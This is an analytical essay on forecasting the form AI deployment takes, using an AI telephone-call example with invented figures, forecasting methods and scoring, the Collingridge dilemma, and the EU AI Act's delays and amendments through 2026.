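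The record of common harms is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how often it happens or how severe it is. Harms will be undercounted when victims are too embarrassed to report them or never discover them.

A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. OpenAI might argue that GPT-2 caused so little trouble because it released the model carefully. One way to check such a claim is to look for a time or place without the precaution. The full GPT-2 was public from late 2019 and LLaMA from 2023, and the predicted flood of disinformation still didn't come, so it is fairly clear that careful release wasn't what prevented it. The staged release could have delayed such a flood by nine months at most.

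Forecasters shouldn't assume that a company's plan for releasing a model will hold. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the model itself leaked 12 days later. Anyone with a copy could then run it without the company's controls.

In the biology laboratory trial, participants used models without safety filters and still did no better on the main measure. So it seems unlikely that filters alone kept ordinary beginners from succeeding at such work in mid-2025. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and it didn't include skilled people, who might make much better use of a model. We also can't infer from it how much the filters on the models of late 2026 are preventing.

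Elections are harder to judge. In 2024 social media companies made commitments about election safety, and Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The American Prospect that the companies should renew them. Near the end of the campaign, Google and OpenAI also stopped their chatbots from answering many questions about the American election. Spending on AI advertisements rose enormously in 2026. The increase might be because the precautions had weakened, but video models had also improved a great deal, and campaigns had two more years to learn to use them.

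A warning may have been worth acting on even if it never comes true. Suppose that holding back a model for nine months costs its users $1 million in lost benefits and would prevent $50 million of harm if the warning is right. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2%. At a risk of about 2%, the harm would not occur 49 times out of 50, and the delay would look like a mistake. OpenAI never published such an estimate for GPT-2, so we can't tell whether its decision was a reasonable precaution or the result of a bad forecast.

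False alarms can do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI in elections could reduce trust in democracy and divert attention from other harms. In 2019 people worried mostly about fake videos of politicians, but almost all existing fake videos were of women who had not agreed to appear in them.

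## Methods for forecasting the form, and for acting when it cannot be forecast

There are several ways to look for evidence about a technology's form before it spreads. One is to count what people have already made with it, as Deeptrace did with deepfakes. A single example is enough to compare the other methods.

In this simplified example, whose figures are all invented, an AI system can now hold a routine telephone call as well as a trained clerk. A forecaster wants to know which form of deployment will account for the most minutes of AI calls in her country three years from now. She lists the possible forms and asks, for each one, who would pay for it, who would have to change their work and who would bear the consequences of its errors.

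| Form | Who pays | Who must change their work | Who bears the errors | Chance of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre clerk for large companies | The company, by the call | Human clerks and their supervisors | Customers, then the company | 35% |
| Receptionist for small businesses | The business, by the month | The owner, who needs an up-to-date online diary | Callers, and the business if it loses bookings | 20% |
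| Prompter that listens and advises a human clerk | The company, for each clerk | The clerks | Mostly the clerk, who gets the blame | 15% |
| Personal assistant that makes calls for its owner | The owner, or advertisers | The businesses that receive the calls | The owner, and businesses left with false bookings | 10% |
| Unwanted sales and fraud calls | A seller or a criminal | Almost nobody | The people who answer | 10% |
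| Something else | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 10% |

The chances add up to 100% because exactly one form can come first. Filling in the other columns shows her that unwanted calls could become common before any of the useful forms, even if they never lead. They don't require anyone to redesign a workplace, and the people who suffer from them have no say in whether they happen.

### What would have to change

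In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suggests asking what would have to change for a new technology to work well, and what would have to change for people to use it. He points out that people often dismiss a new technology as a toy, and supporters often reply that people once said the same about aircraft, but neither remark helps predict what will happen, because some toys change the world and others don't.

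The Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly only 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack, for only 21 seconds. Nothing in principle stopped aircraft from getting much better, and one crossed the English Channel six years later. But the Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so half an hour in the air would have taken nearly two tonnes of fuel, far more than a person can carry. Engineers knew this in 1962, so the comparison doesn't depend on hindsight.

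The telephone forecaster has to ask mainly how people will react. A company that replaces call-centre clerks is changing its own work, and its customers are already used to automated menus. A personal assistant, however, needs strangers to accept its calls. A furniture shop might take one call from a machine, but it would have good reason to block 500 a day asking the price of the same sofa. She therefore gives the personal assistant only 10%, although many people would like one.

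Nobody seems to have measured this method's accuracy on a large set of cases. Evans applied it to self-driving cars and thought it at least possible that progress would stop with the last 10% of the problem unsolved. Waymo's taxis make this look too pessimistic, but much more would still have to change for a driverless family car. The method therefore works better when a forecaster applies it to each form separately.

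Forecasters can also easily overlook a change that nobody has invented yet. Hiram Maxim, who tried to build an aircraft in the late nineteenth century, said he had solved everything except the engine. Steam engines were too heavy for their power, and then the internal combustion engine appeared.

The existing technologies that a new one competes with can also improve. Rosenberg noticed that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after the arrival of the steamships that would replace them. Labour-saving machinery cut the sailing ships' crews by at least two-thirds. A forecaster who compares an AI receptionist with today's automated menus may therefore be making the wrong comparison, because the menus may improve as well.

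### Unusual users, surveys and trials

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, recommended studying *lead users*, people who already have a need that many others will have later and who would gain so much from a solution that they may build one themselves. A researcher identifies a trend, looks for the people furthest along it, finds out what they have made, and then checks whether ordinary customers want it too.

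For telephone calls, a lead user might be a plumber who can't answer the phone while working, or a patient with a chronic illness who spends hours every week on hold to insurers. If several such patients had already set up software to wait on hold for them, the forecaster should raise their estimate of the chance that the technology will be deployed as a personal assistant.

In the best-known test of the method, a 2002 study at the manufacturer 3M found that ideas from lead-user projects had expected annual sales of $146 million after five years, more than eight times as much as ideas from ordinary projects. But these figures were forecasts, not actual sales. It is also hard to tell beforehand whether other people will come to share the unusual needs of lead users.

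Asking the public what it would buy is easier but much less useful. In *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, Elton (1991) reviewed the evidence on new telecommunications services and found no evidence that surveys of potential users had any value for predicting demand. The interviews in the Prestel trial were more useful, probably because the interviewees had used the service for months and didn't have to imagine it.

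Laboratory experiments can't predict demand, but they can test an assumption behind a demand forecast. Experiments on business meetings showed that seeing the other people added much less than the promoters of video conferencing had assumed. By then companies had committed large sums, and the results had little effect on what the companies did. In 1989, American revenue from audio conferencing was $380 million, compared with $203 million from two-way video.

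A field trial comes closer to real use. Elton sets four conditions for a good one:

- It includes enough people for the service to be useful, if they need to reach one another.
- It lasts long enough for the novelty to wear off and for users to learn.
- The organisers study the users and prepare any content beforehand.
- They don't spend so much on building the system that too little is left for running the trial.

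The forecaster could test the AI receptionist fairly well by putting it in 100 dental practices for a year. She would need to promise the practices that they could keep it if it worked, because otherwise they would have little reason to reorganise around it. The personal assistant is much harder to test. The main obstacle to it is that shops may block its calls, and a thousand users scattered across a country would make too few calls for any shop to bother.

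Apart from audio conferencing, very few trials in the 25 years before 1991 had shown significant demand. Two that did were trials of a picture telephone for the criminal justice system in Phoenix, Arizona, and a two-way cable television service for older people in Reading, Pennsylvania. Neither technology then spread widely. Enthusiastic organisers and extra money can make almost anything work in one town, so a trial that fails under good conditions seems more informative than one that succeeds.

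Elton also explains why companies' own forecasts are too optimistic. A manager asking for money is unlikely to say that a product has a 40% chance of success, even if those odds would justify the cost. Elton therefore expected most new services to fail at first and most forecasts to predict success.

### Scenarios, early signs and conditional forecasts

A planner can prepare for several forms without deciding which is most likely. In scenario planning, she writes a few detailed stories about the future and checks how well her plans would work in each. In one story, big companies replace most of their clerks. In another, fraud becomes so common that people stop answering calls from numbers they don't know, which makes both personal assistants and honest sales calls useless. A bank that identifies customers by telephone might do well in the first story and badly in the second.

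Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI the way defence planners do. Planners prepare for a particular war without first agreeing on how likely it is. They should choose scenarios by how plausible, serious and hard to handle they are, and not only by how likely.

Scenarios are difficult to score because most have no probabilities. Sempere writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that scenarios may rely even more than ordinary forecasts on the assumption that the writer knows the shape of what is coming. A set of four scenarios also has no built-in way to show that all four are wrong.

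One remedy is to update forecasts continuously. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends this and considers the *Delphi method* well suited to it. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, a coordinator sends round a summary, and the experts can then revise their answers. After a few rounds, the coordinator reports the median. The coordinator can repeat the survey at regular intervals or when new data arrive. Anonymity stops a forceful person from dominating the group, but the search for consensus may suppress a valuable dissenting answer. Elton also worried that people who become experts in a new field often have a stake in its growth.

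Continuous scanning works better if the forecaster decides in advance what she is looking for. For the telephone system, she might choose these signs:

- **Call-centre clerk:** companies that run call centres start charging for each problem solved instead of each hour worked.
- **Receptionist:** the makers of booking software include one at no extra cost.
- **Prompter:** customers win a legal right to speak to a person.
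- **Personal assistant:** a large phone manufacturer installs one on every new phone.
- **Unwanted calls:** banks report a jump in telephone fraud.
- **Something else:** calls get much longer and end without a booking or a complaint, perhaps because lonely people are phoning for company.

Suppose a phone manufacturer does install an assistant, and she thinks this was four times as likely in a world where personal assistants go on to lead as in one where they don't. Their chance of leading rises from 10% to (0.10 × 4) ÷ (0.10 × 4 + 0.90), or about 31%. The call-centre clerk falls from 35% to 27%, so this one sign would make personal assistants the favourite. The weak point is the "four times", which is her own judgement. She is less likely to adjust it to fit her hopes if she writes it down before the sign appears.

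The council judges a forecast by whether it leads to a better decision than people would have made without it. *Conditional forecasts* help because they can show what a decision would change. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a law that makes companies honour whatever their AI clerks promise. The forecaster thinks call-centre clerks have a 21% chance of leading if the law passes and a 41% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.7 × 0.41 = 35%, as in the table. A legislator could learn nothing about the law's effect from the 35% alone, but could infer from the two conditional forecasts that the effect is probably large.

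If the law never passes, though, nobody will find out whether 21% was right. Sempere notes the same problem with warnings that lead people to take precautions. Conditional figures can also mislead about causes, since a country that passes such a law may already have had unusually bad experiences with AI clerks.

### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster can measure how good her probabilities are with the *Brier rule*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which penalizes the distance between a forecast and the outcome. She writes 1 for the form that led and 0 for every other form, subtracts these from her probabilities, squares the differences and adds them up. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 2.

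If call-centre clerks lead, her score is (0.35 − 1)² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.515. The table compares her with two other forecasters, one who gives all six forms equal chances and one who gives 90% to call-centre clerks and 2% to each of the rest. The last column shows each forecaster's expected score if her probabilities were exactly right.

| Forecast | Call-centre clerks lead | Something else leads | Average |
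|---|---|---|---|
| Hers | 0.515 | 1.015 | 0.785 |
| Equal chances | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 90% on call-centre clerks | 0.012 | 1.772 | 1.156 |

The confident forecaster scores very well if the favourite wins, but scores worse on average than someone who knows nothing. Under this scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the probabilities she really believes.

Her advantage over equal chances is small, at 0.785 against 0.833, and she will do worse than equal chances if any form other than the first two leads. She would need to forecast many such questions to show any skill. Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. Sempere cites experts who earned a Brier score of 0.07 for forecasts of world politics 25 years ahead, but they were forecasting things that change slowly, which may have been easy to get right.

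The Brier rule also does not account for how much a mistake matters. The forecaster gave personal assistants and unwanted calls 10% each, so she gets the same score whichever of the two leads. A telephone regulator would care much more about having missed the fraudulent calls.

### Why questions about form are hard to settle

To score the forecast, a judge has to decide which form led. A chain of 40 dental practices might use one AI system to answer all its calls, which the judge could count as a receptionist or as a call centre. If the system passed half its calls to a person, it might also count as a prompter. The forecaster can write stricter definitions, but Sempere points out that this takes a lot of work and still leaves some ideas vague. Even "leading AI company" needs a rule about how much computing power a company must have used, and how recently.

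Several forms can also succeed at once, and which one leads may depend on the measure. Suppose AI clerks in call centres handle 5 billion minutes at 5 cents a minute, and AI receptionists handle 1 billion minutes at 30 cents. The clerks lead by minutes, but the receptionists lead by revenue, at $300 million to $250 million. It is often better to ask several overlapping questions, such as whether each form will pass a billion minutes or $100 million in sales. This gives a fuller picture, although Sempere admits that forecasters can find sets of very similar questions dull.

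The worst problem arises when nobody has listed the right answer. In a 1964 RAND survey, experts expected household robots and automatic doctors by 1990, but thought home delivery of newspapers by fax might take until 2020. Evans, in *Asking the wrong questions*, finds it more interesting that they left out general-purpose computing, the internet and mobile phones. This may be a little harsh, since one forecast from that year described a central data store with "wide access". He thinks the experts asked what people would automate, and so missed that computers and software would become a platform for almost everything.

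He gives a second example from a 1990 report on telecommunications. It correctly predicted that people would have home computers connected to a network and that these would send data across borders. But it concluded that international telephone calls would increase and that the state telephone monopolies would need to work out how to charge one another. The report considered new uses for the telephone network, whereas telephone calls have since become one of the uses of the internet.

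The question about AI calls has the same fault. If people's agents start booking appointments directly through software, the number of calls could collapse. The question would still have an answer, perhaps call-centre clerks, and the forecaster might score very well for a prediction about the few calls that remained. Sempere describes a similar problem with measuring automation. A company that wants to automate a restaurant may design a different menu and kind of meal, just as portable music players didn't automate concert halls. The forecaster should therefore add a question about the need itself, such as how people will book most of their medical appointments.

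A "something else" category at least reminds the forecaster that her list may be incomplete, but it gives a planner nothing specific to prepare for. There is also no good way to choose its probability. Ten per cent may well be too low, given how many of the products in this history nobody had listed.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Waiting to see what form a technology takes avoids the difficulty of forecasting it, but makes the technology harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what to change. As Collingridge put it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the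 time the effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been fairly easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time everybody could see the pollution, other technologies had come to depend on the car, which made it harder to change. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then a technology also has supporters with an interest in keeping it as it is.

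Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless, and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct, both at little expense. For example, a clinic can reverse its decision to use an AI receptionist more easily if it has a monthly contract and keeps its human receptionists than if it has a five-year contract and no human receptionists.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some prediction. If keeping the human receptionists for a year costs the clinic $60,000, and rehiring after a failure would cost $200,000, keeping them is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 30%. Someone who believed that prediction was impossible could not judge whether the chance was that high.

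This objection seems right, but it weakens Collingridge's theory more than his advice. The clinic only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 30%, which is much easier than forecasting the whole market. Croy suggests a milder version, in which people develop several alternatives and make sure at least some of them are easy to correct. He also points out that total ignorance is rare. In 1990, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of petrol cars.

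Rosenberg, who described new technologies as "unrealized potentials that may take a very large number of eventual shapes", advised trying to resolve the uncertainty sooner. Suppose launching an AI receptionist would cost a company $10 million, and the product would bring in $20 million if it caught on and nothing if it didn't. With a 35% chance of success, the company's expected loss would be $3 million. If a $500,000 trial could show in advance whether the product would catch on, the company would launch only after a good result, and its expected profit would be 0.35 × $10 million − $0.5 million, or $3 million.

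An unreliable trial is worth much less. If half of the products that were going to fail did well in the trial anyway, the company would expect to lose about $250,000. Since successful trials have often not led to successful products, the quality of a trial matters more than how soon it happens.

Elton applied similar reasoning to public policy. He thought nobody could know whether a national broadband network would pay for itself, so he suggested building it at a pace that could be raised or cut as people learned more. Private investors would bear the risk and keep a fair reward if it succeeded, and customers who didn't want the new services wouldn't have to pay for them. He warned that this would be hard to do in practice, and that cautious companies might move too slowly for anyone to learn much.

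### What happened to the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of writing rules before legislators know the form a technology will take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The original plan, as described in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, banned a few practices, put strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, called for some transparency about others, and left the rest mostly alone.

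A system's category depended mainly on its intended purpose. Under this approach, a telephone system that books haircuts mostly has to tell callers they are talking to a machine. If a company sells the same system to interview job applicants, it becomes high-risk, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists employment tools among the high-risk uses.

This works well for a product with one purpose but badly for a model with thousands. The forum discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* quotes a draft saying that systems that can do things like answer questions and translate should not count as having an intended purpose. One commenter noted that this described GPT-3, and that the exclusion might cover every commercially important AI system.

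The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the Parliament had to agree on the law, and both added rules to fill the gap. The Council wrote an article on general-purpose systems, and the Parliament wrote one on the "foundation models" underneath them. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, report that the popularity of ChatGPT surprised legislators in 2023, and that general-purpose AI became one of the most controversial subjects in the negotiations. The negotiations ended in December 2023 with a 36-hour session. The final law has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which applies regardless of how a company sells them.

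Some people in Brussels had noticed general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, too soon after ChatGPT's release for the drafters to have started from nothing. In Brussels, as at OpenAI, the surprise was how many people would use the technology once it came as a free chat page.

The law came into force in August 2024, with different rules due to apply at different times. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments because preparations were running late (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The final version of these amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated July 8, 2026.

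| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
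| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Legislators also softened a duty to train staff to use AI and moved machinery under its own safety law. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as one unless its failure would endanger people.

The delay happened mainly because technical standards weren't ready. Companies rely on these standards because following an official one lets them presume that they are obeying the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published the first of the standards for high-risk AI in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished.

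The high-risk rules, which legislators had planned since 2021, are late, while the rules for models, which they added in a hurry, arrived on time. This doesn't show that rules for models are better, because the high-risk rules cover many industries, each with its own procedures, whereas only a few companies make the most capable models. The Commission has relied on a code of practice for those companies and had not requested formal standards by October 2026.

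The delay could be useful if legislators learn something from it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that they only bought time, and that the changes were more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the underlying problem is that the law demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't change that.

Waiting also lets products become established. A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same design without meeting them, until it makes a significant change. Years later, an employer could therefore still be buying an AI interviewer that never had to meet the rules. This is a small version of Collingridge's dilemma, although AI products change so often that many will lose the exemption fairly soon.

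### Rules for uses, models and outcomes

Legislators can base a rule on what people use AI for, on the underlying model, or on the results of that use. Each type of rule depends on a different kind of forecast.

| Rule tied to | Example for telephone AI | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A company must test an AI interviewer for bias | Puts the effort where mistakes are serious | Legislators have to foresee the use, and a product can change its purpose |
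| Model | The developer must test and document the model behind the calls | Covers uses nobody listed, with few companies to supervise | Burdens harmless uses too, and misses faults in how others build on the model |
| Outcome | A company must compensate anyone its AI defrauds | Works whatever form the product takes | Often comes after the harm, and the cause can be hard to prove |

Rules for specific uses depend most on an accurate forecast of form. They are still the natural choice for recruitment or credit, where legislators have long experience of what goes wrong and the harm is much the same whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would do little for lonely people who phone an AI receptionist for company, because nobody would have listed that as a high-risk use.

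Rules for models depend on forecasting which capabilities are dangerous. Forecasters have generally done better on capabilities than on effects, which makes this easier in one way. But the same model may book haircuts in one product and commit fraud in another, and testing the model can't show how it will behave once somebody connects it to a bank's records.

Outcome rules need the least foresight, but they depend on identifying who is responsible. Suppose a company's telephone system causes $4 million of harm a year and safeguards would cost $1 million. If victims can trace only one harm in ten to the company, it will expect to pay $400,000 and do better without the safeguards. The law could multiply the damages by ten, but a small company might go bankrupt, and no payment would be enough after a catastrophe.

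The new European ban on intimate images combines these approaches. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page bans selling a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also bans selling a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that users can get without much technical work. Selling a general image editor that undresses people on request could therefore break the law even if its maker never intended that use. Developers can still build models capable of producing such images, and users break this rule only if they use a system for that purpose.

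This seems a sensible design when the form is uncertain. It applies whether the tool is an app, a website or a chatbot inside a social network, and it applies before anyone gets hurt. It requires the harm to be foreseeable, as this one had long been. Deeptrace counted the videos in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act and seven years before the ban took effect. Legislators had the evidence they needed about this harm, so a better forecast would probably have made little difference.

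All these rules could still miss a form of deployment that legislators didn't consider. As Gstrein and colleagues explain, the AI Act mainly covers systems that companies put on the market or into service, and it exempts those meant only for research and development. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research might therefore avoid many of the duties that would apply if it sold the same model to the public.
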